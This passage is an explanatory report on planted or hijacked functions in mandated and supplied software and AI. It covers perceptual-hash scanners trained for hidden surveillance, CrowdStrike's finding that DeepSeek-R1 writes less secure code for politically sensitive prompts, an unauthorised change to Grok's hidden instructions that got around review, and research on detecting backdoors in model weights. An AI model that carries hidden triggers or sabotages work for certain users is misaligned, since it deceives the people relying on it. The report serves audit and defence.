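
The security errors were exploitable flaws in government-mandated software. The political phrases are harder to classify. If parents thought they were getting a pornography filter, the hidden list fits the definition of a planted function. But China censors political content openly, and officials may have seen political filtering as part of what they had ordered.

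The order applied to computer makers, so owners could remove Green Dam if they knew its administrator password. Removing it left some logs of their activity behind. The government postponed the requirement on 30 June and later limited it to places such as schools and internet cafés. Security was one of several objections, along with censorship and the short deadline. By then the requirement had attracted outside researchers, as had happened with South Korea's banking programs.

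### An image scanner with a second purpose

More recent proposals for client-side scanning would put a filter on the sender's phone to check pictures for child sexual abuse material before encryption. With end-to-end encryption, a messaging company can't do this check on its servers.

The phone can't store the illegal images themselves, so it stores a short code for each one. Unlike the fingerprints that browsers use to check scripts, these codes, called perceptual hashes, change very little when someone crops or recolours a picture. Let H(X) be the code for picture X, and d₁ to dₙ the codes of the known illegal images. The scanner flags X if, for at least one i,

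f(H(X), dᵢ) < T

where f measures how different two codes are and T is a threshold. Raising T catches more altered copies of illegal images but also flags more innocent pictures.

In modern scanners, H is a neural network with millions of parameters, enough to learn more than one task. Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, trained such networks both to find copies of known images and to flag new photos of one person. They trained ten, each to flag a different person, and compared them with ten ordinary ones.

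| What the researchers measured | Ordinary scanner | Scanner with a second purpose |
|---|---|---|
| New photos of the target that it recognised | 1.2% | 67.2% |
| New photos of other people that it recognised | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Innocent pictures flagged, per million | 2,873 | 2,774 |

These are medians, and the results varied a lot between targets. The altered scanners matched ordinary ones at finding copies of known images and raised no more false alarms, so their performance would not have revealed the alteration. A single scanner trained for all ten targets still recognised them about half the time.

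The supplier had to provide the scanner, set the threshold, and get at least one specially prepared entry into the list of illegal images. It also needed photos of the target, and recognition was much worse with fewer than 50. It had to be able to see the flagged pictures too. Jain and colleagues consider this level of access realistic for an organisation that supplies scanners under a government mandate.

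They argue that an auditor who inspected the network and the list of codes would see nothing suspicious. But they do not claim that the second purpose is undetectable, since an auditor who suspected a particular target could test the scanner with photos of that person.

The researchers showed this only in the laboratory, using public photo collections in place of illegal images, and did not run the scanner on anyone's phone. No scanner in use is known to have a second purpose like this planted in it. Finding one person this way would be laborious. The paper estimates that people send 4.5 billion images a day over encrypted platforms, so mistaking even one picture in a million for the target would produce 4,500 wrong matches a day.

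Hooda, Labunets and colleagues (2022), in *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance*, altered the list of image codes that a scanner checks photos against, without changing the scanner itself. By changing 5 percent of the codes, they achieved a surveillance rate of more than 40 percent for photos taken at a chosen location. The main US list reportedly has more than 5 million codes, so 5 percent would be at least 250,000 entries, which would be hard to change without the list's keepers noticing. The study also found that scanners that were better at recognising altered copies of illegal images were easier to misuse.

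### The case for scanning and the law in the EU

Companies have matched pictures against lists of known abuse images for years. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such images, calls the technology effective and privacy-preserving. The same article reports that Spanish civil society groups found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. EU governments argue that voluntary reports from companies help the police identify victims and stop images from spreading. Matching is less intrusive than having employees look through people's messages, because the system ideally reports only the pictures that match.

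EU law currently allows scanning but does not require it. CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026) reports that a temporary exemption from the EU's rules on private communications lapsed on 3 April 2026. The Council, which represents the member states, restored it on 23 July, and it runs until 3 April 2028. At the European Parliament's request, it excludes end-to-end encrypted messages. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo scan voluntarily, according to Reuter's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026).

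Negotiations on a permanent law continue. The European Commission's 2022 proposal included scanning encrypted messages. By late November 2026 negotiators had provisionally excluded them. But Reuter describes a document leaked on 1 December in which Ireland, which chairs the Council, proposed dropping the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could permit client-side scanning. The negotiators plan to finish on 8 December, though they still disagree on important points. If they fail, the temporary rules stay in force.

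EU governments and the European Parliament also disagree about whose messages companies may scan and what they may look for. At least nine governments want to let companies search for known child abuse images, new ones, and adults who approach children for sex. Detecting new images or such approaches requires judging unfamiliar material, so errors are harder to avoid than when matching known images. The Parliament wants searches limited to specific users and known images, with approval in advance. Breyer (2026), who campaigns against indiscriminate scanning, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter opposing it.

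The research on hidden purposes matters most for encrypted services, where a scanner on the phone would give someone access that nobody had before. The phone's owner would have to trust whoever supplied the scanner. On an unencrypted service, the company can already see every picture and could run face recognition without disguising it.

### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

Content rules can also influence how a company trains a model, in which case there may be no separate filter to inspect. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone can download. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, reports that R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. CrowdStrike tested the downloaded model, so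 any filters on DeepSeek's website or app could not have affected the answers.

The audit used 50 programming tasks from ten areas of security. CrowdStrike combined each task with 121 wordings of the instructions. Most wordings specified who the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan, and one added nothing. The added details were irrelevant to the tasks, so they should not have changed how secure the code was. CrowdStrike sent every combination five times because a model can answer the same request differently each time. That made 30,250 requests (121 × 50 × 5) for each model.

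An AI judge scored each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check the judge, a person scored 85 randomly chosen answers the same way. The judge was right about whether the code was vulnerable in 91 percent of them.

Uren (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* that 19 percent of R1's answers were insecure when the prompt had no added wording, compared with 16 percent for a Western model. The share rose to 27.2 percent when CrowdStrike told R1 that it was writing code for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

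In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete web application with several politically sensitive details, including a reference to Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. R1 produced a working site but left out the login checks, so anyone could open the page for managing users' accounts. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws in every version. A similar request for a football fan club's website produced milder flaws.

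R1 also refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. Sometimes R1 planned the code in detail and then declined to write it.

#### How strong the numbers are

CrowdStrike describes the rise from 19 to 27.2 percent as almost 50 percent, but it is 43 percent, or 8.2 percentage points. Each wording has 250 answers (50 tasks, five times each), so the audit's best-known result depends on a difference of about 20 insecure answers, with 68 for the added wording and 47 or 48 without it.

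The standard error shows how much such a difference typically varies by chance. If all the answers are independent, it is

√(0.19 × 0.81 / 250 + 0.272 × 0.728 / 250) ≈ 0.0375

or 3.75 percentage points. The observed difference is 2.2 times as large. If the wording had no effect, a difference of at least this size would occur about 3 percent of the time. In reality the answers are not fully independent, because each task appears five times under each wording. Using the same tasks in both groups removes some of the chance variation, but a few unusual tasks could still have a large influence on the result.

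CrowdStrike compared 120 wordings with the plain instructions, and three or four of them would probably differ enough by chance, in one direction or the other, to give a probability of 3 percent. That probability would be fairly persuasive if CrowdStrike had tested only one wording. A common correction divides the usual 5 percent limit by the number of comparisons. By that standard, the Tibet wording would have needed about 33 percent insecure answers to stand out on its own.

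Uren suspects that CrowdStrike picked particularly bad results. CrowdStrike did not publish the rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong, or Tibet without the industrial control system. It reports that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs, and Tibet made the code significantly less secure, but not whether it corrected for the number of comparisons.

The Tibet wording also added two details at once, the industrial control system and the location. In September 2025 the Washington Post reported earlier CrowdStrike results in which 22.8 percent of R1's answers were insecure when the request was for industrial control system code and named no place or group. If that figure also applies to the final audit, adding Tibet accounts for only 4.4 percentage points, about one standard error.

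In the same early results, 42.1 percent of the answers were insecure when the request said the Islamic State would run the control system. R1 refused many requests that mentioned the group, so this figure may come from fewer than 250 answers. Even with only 100, the difference would be more than three standard errors. The published figures are therefore better evidence that some wordings affect the security of R1's code than that mentioning Tibet does.

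CrowdStrike appears to have the data for a much better test. Its total of 121 wordings would fit 12 general settings combined with nine political options, counting "none" as an option in each list, plus 13 named organisations used on their own. Tibet would then appear in 12 wordings with 250 answers each, and CrowdStrike could compare those 3,000 answers with 3,000 for the same settings without a political detail. A difference of 8 points between groups that large would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

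The AI judge is a smaller worry. If it made the same kinds of mistake for every wording, its errors would tend to hide a real difference. But if its input included the word "Tibet", it might have scored the same code more harshly. CrowdStrike does not say whether it removed the wording before scoring.

#### Why it might happen

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". According to CrowdStrike's summary, they prohibit content that could endanger national security or undermine national unity, and require providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities. The rules do not require services to generate insecure code.

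CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the party line may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, which made its work worse in general. This would be an example of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow subject changes its behaviour in unrelated areas. If this explanation is right, the insecure code is a side effect of a legal requirement.

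CrowdStrike acknowledges that it lacks the information to determine the cause. The Islamic State result also suggests that Chinese content rules may not be needed to explain the findings, because writing from all over the world describes that group in hostile terms. One test would be to repeat the audit on R1 1776, a version of the model that the American company Perplexity retrained to answer questions that R1 avoided. If political details no longer made a difference, DeepSeek's political training would be the likely cause.

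CrowdStrike sells security products, which it advertises at the end of its report, so it benefits when companies worry about AI-written code. It also calls R1's refusals an "intrinsic kill switch", a dramatic name for a model declining a request. Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman who had sponsored a bill to ban DeepSeek from US government devices, told Politico that the research showed the Chinese Communist Party would use any tool to undermine American security. CrowdStrike's view that sabotage is unlikely does not support that conclusion.

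CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model trained on R1's answers and found similar, often stronger effects. This is the closest thing to a replication, but it is not independent confirmation, because the same team ran the test and the model had learned from R1. The published figures also do not cover DeepSeek's newer models.

CrowdStrike advises companies to test a coding assistant in the setting where they will use it. This advice is sensible even if the Tibet result was due to chance, because a standard test with neutral wording would have shown only the 19 percent rate.

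### Audits of moderation services

Many companies use an outside moderation service instead of building their own filter. They send it text and get back a verdict or a score, but they usually can't see how the service reached it. Laws such as the UK's Online Safety Act require many platforms to deal with illegal content, but using one of these services to do it is a custom rather than a legal requirement.

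Outsiders can audit a moderation service by sending it texts whose correct classification they already know. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) did this in *Lost in Moderation*, sending about five million queries to five widely used services. The services often relied on words for groups of people, such as "black", to recognise hate speech. As a result, they blocked harmless posts about minorities and replies that argued against hate, but missed hateful messages that used coded language. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

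Moderation services also differ in what they flag. For *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025), Fasching and Lelkes tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups and found that the same sentence could count as hate speech in one system and be acceptable in another. A platform that switches suppliers may therefore change what its users can say without changing its rules.

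A platform's rules can also change in practice even if it keeps the same supplier. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), Dai, Lurie and colleagues describe AI Watchman, a system that repeatedly sends AI services material on more than 400 social issues and records what they flag or refuse. It covered OpenAI's moderation service, two of OpenAI's chat models, and DeepSeek in English and Chinese. It detected changes in moderation policy, including some that the companies had not announced.

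A supplier may have innocent reasons for changing a filter without notice. It may have corrected an error, or may not want to tell spammers what it has learned to detect. But the customer remains responsible for what its platform blocks. The customer can't check the filter against a stored fingerprint, as a website can with a script, because the filter runs on the supplier's computers. It can only look for changes by keeping its own set of test messages and sending them through the filter regularly.

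The errors these audits recorded look like side effects of filters that handle context badly, and none of the three studies found a planted function. But their method would be unlikely to find one, because auditors would notice a hidden rule about a particular company or politician only if their test messages happened to mention that name.

### The change to Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025, people who asked Grok about baseball or other everyday subjects on the social network X got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Like most chatbots, it receives standing instructions, which users do not normally see, with every question.

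xAI explained the next day that someone had changed these instructions at about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, to make Grok give a particular answer on a political topic. The company called the change unauthorised and said it had violated internal policies. xAI had a review process for such changes, but whoever made this one had got around it. The company did not name the person or explain how they had done it.

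By xAI's account, this was a planted function if the person who made the change worked there. If an outsider used a stolen login, it was a hijacked component. Either way, the change affected a moderation layer that companies use by custom, not because a law requires it. Reviewers apparently never saw the new text, so it did not get past them by seeming routine.

Grok's users noticed the change within hours because the answers had nothing to do with their questions. An instruction that slightly altered its answers about one politician or product could have lasted much longer. Three months earlier, users had found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee for adding it without asking colleagues.

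After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor its answers around the clock. Outsiders can check the published instructions for anything suspicious, but they have to trust that the published text is the one in use. Publishing the instructions also does not reveal the rest of the system. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages, and xAI blamed an update to other code that had been active for 16 hours.

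Published instructions also cannot show what a model learned in training. Uren describes Grok insisting in November 2025 that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Such answers could come from the instructions, the training, or users who provoke them, and outsiders cannot easily tell which.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

If one employee can quietly change a chatbot's behaviour, the company that makes it can too. The US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, made a similar point in a dispute with Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude.

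The dispute began over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In late February and early March 2026, the government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its products. It also banned defence contractors from doing business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

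The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. This argument has a real technical basis. A supplier decides how to train a model and often how to update it, and a customer can't read a model's parameters as a programmer reads source code. A military customer might therefore not notice if a supplier had made a model work badly for purposes the supplier opposed. The customer also has reason to act before any sabotage happens, because discovering it during a war would be too late.

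Anthropic replied that the government could buy a different model. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer told the court the law required less intrusive measures than a label usually reserved for companies from adversary countries. Anthropic also says that the government did not give it the legally required notice and chance to respond, and is punishing it for disagreeing.

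The government's concern that a supplier could influence its model applies to every company that trains and updates one, including those that accept the department's terms. Telling a dangerous supplier from a safe one therefore requires further evidence, such as signs of bad intent or poor controls. Anthropic's two restrictions are weak evidence of hidden sabotage, because the company stated them openly in its contract. But they showed that it was willing to refuse some military uses, which a customer planning for a war could reasonably take into account.

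Two courts reached different results partly because, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief, each of the government's designations rests on a separate statute.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court in California | Temporarily blocks the designation under a defence procurement law |
| April | Federal appeals court in Washington | Refuses to pause the other designation, made under a 2018 law on supply-chain security |
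| August | Federal district court in California | Rules against the government on the first designation |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court in Washington | Upholds the second designation by two votes to one |

In April, the Washington court sided with the government, according to MeriTalk, after weighing financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. In August, the California judge called the government's record "slim". According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, published by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in November 2026, the California court found the first designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The firm also says the Washington majority accepted the argument about Anthropic's influence over its models.

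The case fits none of the four kinds, because the argument is over what a supplier might do. It also reverses the usual pattern of a required feature, since a dominant customer demanded fewer restrictions and treated the supplier's refusal as a reason for distrust.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argued on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

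## Checks that limit what a required component can do

A company that is required to have a feature must run some version of it, whereas the Pentagon could stop using Claude and buy another model. The company can still choose the version, check who built it, and restrict what it can access.

### Pinning a version

Version pinning means naming the exact release of a package that a build may use. A lock file does this most reliably, because it records a hash of every file as well as the version number, and installation stops if a downloaded file doesn't match its hash. PyPI warns that a list of names and version numbers without hashes, such as the one `pip freeze` produces, is not a lock file.

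PyPI estimates that at least half of LiteLLM installations avoided the March attack because they were set to use a version their owners had already chosen. In October, anyone who ran the ready-made copy labelled "main-stable" at the wrong time got the malicious version, PyTorchKR reports, because the label pointed to the newest release.

Without pinning, even a careful review can quickly become worthless. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company SafeDep, in which an add-on for AI agents used a package without specifying its version. A reviewer would have found nothing wrong because no malicious version of the package existed yet, but a later version could make the add-on malicious without any change to the add-on's own files. Pinning would have prevented this with almost no effort from the add-on's author.

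But pinning also preserves flaws. *YUL* (2026), a paper on AI coding agents, calls a package stale if a project's settings don't fetch its latest release. It treats stale packages as a security risk because attackers know their flaws. A company that had pinned one of the tampered XZ Utils releases would have kept the backdoor until someone changed the setting.

### A seven-day wait

Many update tools can ignore a release until it reaches a certain age. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined this option in Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates. Of 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot, 135 adopted a waiting period in the first ten months after the option's general release. Seven days was the most common choice.

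If a company had set a seven-day wait for new releases before the attacks on guardrails-ai and LiteLLM, its tools would have ignored the guardrails-ai release of 11 May until 18 May and the LiteLLM release of 21 October until 28 October. Researchers identified the guardrails-ai release within about two hours, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-206* (2026), and PyPI stopped offering the LiteLLM release even sooner, so neither would have reached the company.

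Datadog Security Labs calculates that a much shorter wait of 12 hours would also have stopped the attacks on Axios, a JavaScript package for web requests, and on Nx, a tool for building software.

| Tampered release | Time before discovery or removal |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| guardrails-ai, May 2026 | About 2 hours |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Axios, March 2026 | About 3 hours |
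| Telnyx, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| Nx, August 2025 | About 4 hours |
| XZ Utils, February 2024 | 34 days |

A waiting period can miss a backdoor like the one in XZ Utils, which was built to go unnoticed. Most of the other attacks stole credentials from as many machines as possible and drew attention quickly.

The security engineer William Woodruff, who popularised waiting periods in November 2025, examined ten prominent attacks. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that eight of them had a window of less than a week. Woodruff concluded that waiting would reduce exposure by 80 to 90 percent. Ten cases are weak support for that estimate, since a single attack changes the result by ten percentage points. The sample also includes only discovered attacks, so the estimate is probably too high.

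#### What the delay costs

Waiting also delays repairs. LiteLLM (2026) finished fixing a critical flaw on 6 October. The flaw let anyone who could reach the gateway over the network become its administrator and, in some setups, then run code on the server. It affected only customers with an enterprise licence, so LiteLLM offered them the repair privately before publishing it on 27 October. A company that waits seven days before installing any update would not have installed the public version until 3 November.

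LiteLLM now assumes that attackers start when a fix is released, without waiting for an official warning, because anyone can ask an AI model to compare the old and new code and find the flaw. Attackers exploited another LiteLLM flaw within 36 hours of its disclosure. At that speed, the company that waited a week would have been exposed to attacks for five and a half days.

In this case the harm would have fallen mostly on enterprise customers who missed the private offer. Some probably did miss it, since LiteLLM had trouble reaching everyone and kept the repair private a week longer than planned.

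The usual answer is to make an exception for security fixes, which PyPI notes that Dependabot and Renovate, a similar tool, do by default. The exception should cover the version that contains the fix, rather than whichever version is newest. On 15 October, Woollacott (2026) reported in *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* that LiteLLM users were advised to install a patch immediately. Anyone who waited until 21 October and requested the newest version could have installed the malware.

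Attackers could also abuse an exception, because someone who controls a project could describe a malicious release as an urgent repair. Readers debated this in the comments on *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026). One replied that few attackers would want to attach a public vulnerability report to their malware, since the report would attract the people they hope to avoid.

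An extra week is short compared with the months that some projects already take to adopt security fixes. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) covers projects that use packages from Maven, a registry for Java. Dependabot proposed security updates to these projects, but developers still had to accept them. Among fixes adopted with Dependabot's help, 63.8 percent arrived more than 30 days late and 46.9 percent more than 90 days late.

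#### Who looks first

A waiting period works only if someone else finds the malware in the meantime. Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that people who wait use everyone else as unpaid testers. Woodruff replies that people who wait rely mainly on security companies, which make money by finding malware quickly.

The cases support both. In March, the malware in LiteLLM was noticed because it crashed users' machines, so the warning came through harm to the victims. In October, researchers at the security company Upwind were the first to report the problem, according to PyTorchKR. Andres Freund found the XZ backdoor because a test machine was running new software that more cautious users had not installed yet.

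Paterson proposes that the registry hold every new release for a few days while automatic scanners and volunteers examine it. The Linux distribution Debian already makes packages wait 2 to 10 days before they enter its testing version. A queue at PyPI would protect people who never configured a wait of their own and give maintainers time to notice a release they hadn't approved. In October, the attacker could switch off LiteLLM's own rules but would have had no control over a queue at PyPI.

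Woodruff agrees that a queue would be better but doubts that developers would give up instant publication. PyPI had announced no plan for a queue by April 2026. Willison (2026) reports that it has since made a smaller change and now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, so an attacker can't add a file to an old, trusted version.

### Signatures and provenance

A signature on a package, like one on a web script, proves only where the file came from. A provenance record also identifies the source code and build process that produced the file. PyPI supports signed provenance records, which let users notice when a release did not come through the project's normal process.

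That would have been useful in March, when attackers used stolen credentials to upload LiteLLM files directly. But LiteLLM had not yet adopted PyPI's system, so a missing record would not have alerted users. LiteLLM had adopted the system by October, but this time the attacker used the normal process, so the malicious file carried a signature that correctly identified its origin.

A provenance record might still have helped if it had been detailed enough to name the attacker's repository, which would have looked wrong to anyone who knew the official one. A record that named only the release process would have looked normal.

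A signature is only as trustworthy as the controls over the system that produces it. Jensen and Wang explain that GitHub treated the token stolen from the owner as having already passed two-factor authentication, so it did not ask for the second factor again before sensitive changes. The company can make such an attack harder by keeping the final approval somewhere the owner's account cannot change it.

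A signature can also help investigators afterwards. The one on GoldenSpy named Chenkuo Network Technology, which gave Trustwave a company to question.

### Ingredient lists

Software bills of materials (SBOMs), which list a product's components, would have spared many organisations a long search for copies of Log4j. After the October attack, a company with an up-to-date SBOM could have quickly checked whether any of its products contained LiteLLM 1.107.0.

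An SBOM lists a product's components but doesn't describe what they do. Before anyone discovered the XZ backdoor, a correct SBOM would just have listed XZ Utils and its version number. The SBOM for Intelligent Tax would probably not have included GoldenSpy, because the tax program downloaded it two hours after installation.

The lists are often inaccurate too. US agency staff told Hamer and colleagues that different tools produce different lists for the same software. Many lists also leave out the components inside other components, which is where Log4j was often found. One participant asks suppliers for their source code and generates the list independently, but few customers are important enough to get the code.

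Staff at the same meeting did find the lists useful. One said that an SBOM let them check only the components that had changed in each new version, instead of reanalysing the whole product. Another expected the lists to embarrass companies into replacing outdated components.

### Rebuilding the software

A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source code, tools and instructions gets an identical file. Builds often differ for harmless reasons, such as a tool that writes the current time into the file. Once developers remove these differences, independent organisations can each rebuild a package and compare the files' fingerprints. If three organisations do this, an attacker has to tamper with all three builds as well as the original to avoid a mismatch.

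After the March attack, *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* described the mismatch between LiteLLM's source code and its package as a risk. The October attack also left a mismatch. According to PyTorchKR, the official source code for version 1.107.0 was clean, so a rebuild from it would have exposed the compromised package despite its valid signature.

The result of a rebuild can depend on which copy of the source code is used. Rebuilding XZ Utils from the archive that distributors downloaded would have reproduced the backdoor, because that archive contained the full build script.

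Customers who receive only a finished program can't rebuild it from source code. For software like Intelligent Tax or the Korean banking programs, a regulator could ask a trusted laboratory to rebuild the program under a confidentiality agreement. The laboratory would also have to read the source code, since a matching build would show only that the program came from that code.

### Limiting what a component can reach

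A company can also assume that a component may turn malicious and give it as little access as possible. For example, the filter that checks the insurance customer's question about knee surgery needs only the question, a set of rules and a way to return its verdict, so the company can deny it access to the internet, the company's AI keys and the customer's claim file.

Developers usually load such a filter inside the chatbot's own program, but the company could run it as a separate program with no network connection. The tampered guardrails-ai release would then have been unable to download its second program. Even if the package itself had contained the malicious code, that code would have had no keys to steal and no way to send the question out.

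An isolated filter could still approve dangerous answers or block harmless ones, and a filter that masks names could also change other words. Some filters need internet access because they send each message to a larger model that classifies it. The company can allow a connection to that address only, but it has to trust whoever receives the messages.

A gateway needs outside connections, but a company that uses three AI providers can limit it to three addresses. In October, the LiteLLM malware sent stolen data to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own and had been registered eight days earlier. The resemblance might have fooled a person, but a list of permitted addresses requires an exact match. Such lists are harder to apply to developers' laptops, which may contact hundreds of sites a day.

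This defence would have been much weaker in the M.E.Doc case, because the attackers controlled the maker's own update server, which customers had to allow if they wanted updates. NotPetya spread from machines running M.E.Doc to others, so keeping the tax software on a separate computer with no route to the rest of the company's network could have contained much of the damage.

Excessive access is common. Yun and colleagues cite a study of about 447,000 automated tasks on GitHub, which found that 99.8 percent had more access than they needed. Developers have little incentive to fix this, because a task with too much access works until someone attacks it, while one with too little fails immediately.

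### Inspecting a model's weights

A customer can learn little about a trained AI model from most of these checks. Anyone can verify the fingerprint of a model's file, but rebuilding a large model from its training data would be extremely expensive and might not give the same result. The remaining option is to examine the model's weights (its parameters).

Older model file formats can contain program code that runs when someone loads the model, but scanners can find this code easily. Newer formats avoid the problem by storing only data. Neither precaution reveals a backdoor that the model learned in training, because the backdoor is made of the same kind of numbers as the rest of the model.

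In February 2026 Microsoft researchers described a scanner for learned backdoors in language models. Models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the hidden behaviour, and the scanner uses those traces to reconstruct the signal that probably triggers it. It worked on models with up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner needs the weights, so customers can't use it on a model they reach only through a supplier's service. It also works best if the signal always produces the same output. A backdoor that makes code slightly less secure would be harder to find, because there is no fixed phrase to look for.

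Another method is to monitor a model while it runs. In 2024 Anthropic researchers built backdoors into models by training them to misbehave when given a certain signal. They found that a simple test of the models' internal activity could usually detect when the models were about to misbehave. But the researchers had built these backdoors themselves, and a backdoor that arose another way might look different inside the model. The test also gives no warning until the signal is present.

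Scanning also has theoretical limits. In 2022 the computer scientist Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved, under standard assumptions in cryptography, that a malicious trainer can add a backdoor that nobody could feasibly find by testing the model's answers. For one simple type of model, they proved that even someone with all the weights and the training data could not find it. A clean scan therefore can't certify a model as safe, although the proof doesn't show that real backdoors are usually so well hidden. The customer still has to limit what the model can reach and test it on the work it will do.

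### Advice for people who write the rules

In their Korean banking study, Yun and colleagues suggest that the programs' flaws may have lasted so long partly because people had to use them and there was no effective way to patch or withdraw them. They also recommend that governments pair any mandate for a specific technology with strong rules for maintenance and updates.

Requiring an outcome without specifying the product would be better still. A bank that has to confirm a customer's identity can use WebAuthn, an open login standard that browsers already support and that Yun and colleagues recommend as a replacement for custom security programs. Such standards also go through public review before browsers adopt them. For example, browser developers raised privacy concerns about a proposal to let web pages use USB devices.

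Outcome rules don't guarantee that firms will use a variety of products. Ukraine required electronic tax returns but left the choice of program open, and a large share of its firms chose M.E.Doc. A regulator who sees that happening could encourage competitors, or at least inspect the dominant product more often.

Outside researchers need permission to examine required programs. Many of the Korean suppliers had built in protection against reverse engineering, and the researchers could not fully take apart one of the seven programs. A law that makes people install a program could also protect researchers who examine it, set deadlines for repairs, and require the supplier to publish each flaw once users have had time to update. Yun and colleagues call for clear procedures for reporting and repairing flaws, and for regular security assessments, because the suppliers' responses varied so much.

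Their evidence supports an expiry date, though they do not propose one. The legal duty ended in 2015, but the software stayed. The rule should specify who removes the installed programs when a requirement ends, by what date, and whether a bank may continue to demand them. The removal should include leftovers such as root certificates.

Three current policies follow some of this advice.

| Policy | What it asks for | Who usually checks | Timing |
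|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Secure products, component lists, updates and reports of exploited flaws | The manufacturer, with outside assessors for some sensitive products | Reporting from 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk AI systems | The provider | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
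| US software attestations | A supplier's statement that it develops software securely | The supplier | Optional for each agency since January 2026 |

The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, mostly specifies outcomes that manufacturers must achieve. They must sell products without known exploitable flaws, limit the ways an attacker can get in, and normally provide security updates for at least five years. They must also give outsiders a way to report flaws and publish information about those they fix. If attackers are exploiting a flaw, the manufacturer has 24 hours to send the authorities an initial warning.

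The Act is weaker against a dishonest manufacturer. Most manufacturers are allowed to assess their own products, and the Act gives independent researchers no general right to read the code. The required component list only needs to include top-level dependencies, so a manufacturer could leave out a copy of Log4j contained in another package.

Article 15 of the AI Act lists several attacks that providers must address where appropriate, including tampering with training data and with ready-made models that a provider builds on. It doesn't prescribe a method, which is sensible while techniques for inspecting weights are still developing. But its security duty concerns unauthorised outsiders who try to alter a system, so a function planted by the provider itself would have to be found some other way.

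US policy has moved towards fewer obligations. In 2022 the government told agencies to obtain statements from suppliers that they followed secure development practices. Executive Order 14144 of January 2025 would have added technical evidence that computers could check, including provenance. Another order removed that plan in June, and participants told Hamer and colleagues that the government had not thought it through. In January 2026 the White House budget office also withdrew the general requirement for the statements. Each agency now decides what evidence it needs, and may still ask for a statement or an SBOM.

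### Cost and box-ticking

The budget office justified its decision partly by arguing that the old policy put compliance ahead of real investment in security. That criticism has some merit, because a statement about how a company develops software is easy to sign and would not have revealed any of the tampered releases of 2026. But the technical evidence in the cancelled plan could have been more useful, and an agency that now has to choose its own checks may choose fewer.

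Real checks take money and time. When LiteLLM ran its private channel for security fixes, it had to build, test and publish every release twice, and its release engineers spent most of three weeks on this and the related repairs. LiteLLM says it could not continue that way. Smaller projects have even less capacity, and the volunteers behind XZ Utils or Log4j could not have paid for an independent audit. If governments or large companies want such checks on free software, they will probably have to fund them.

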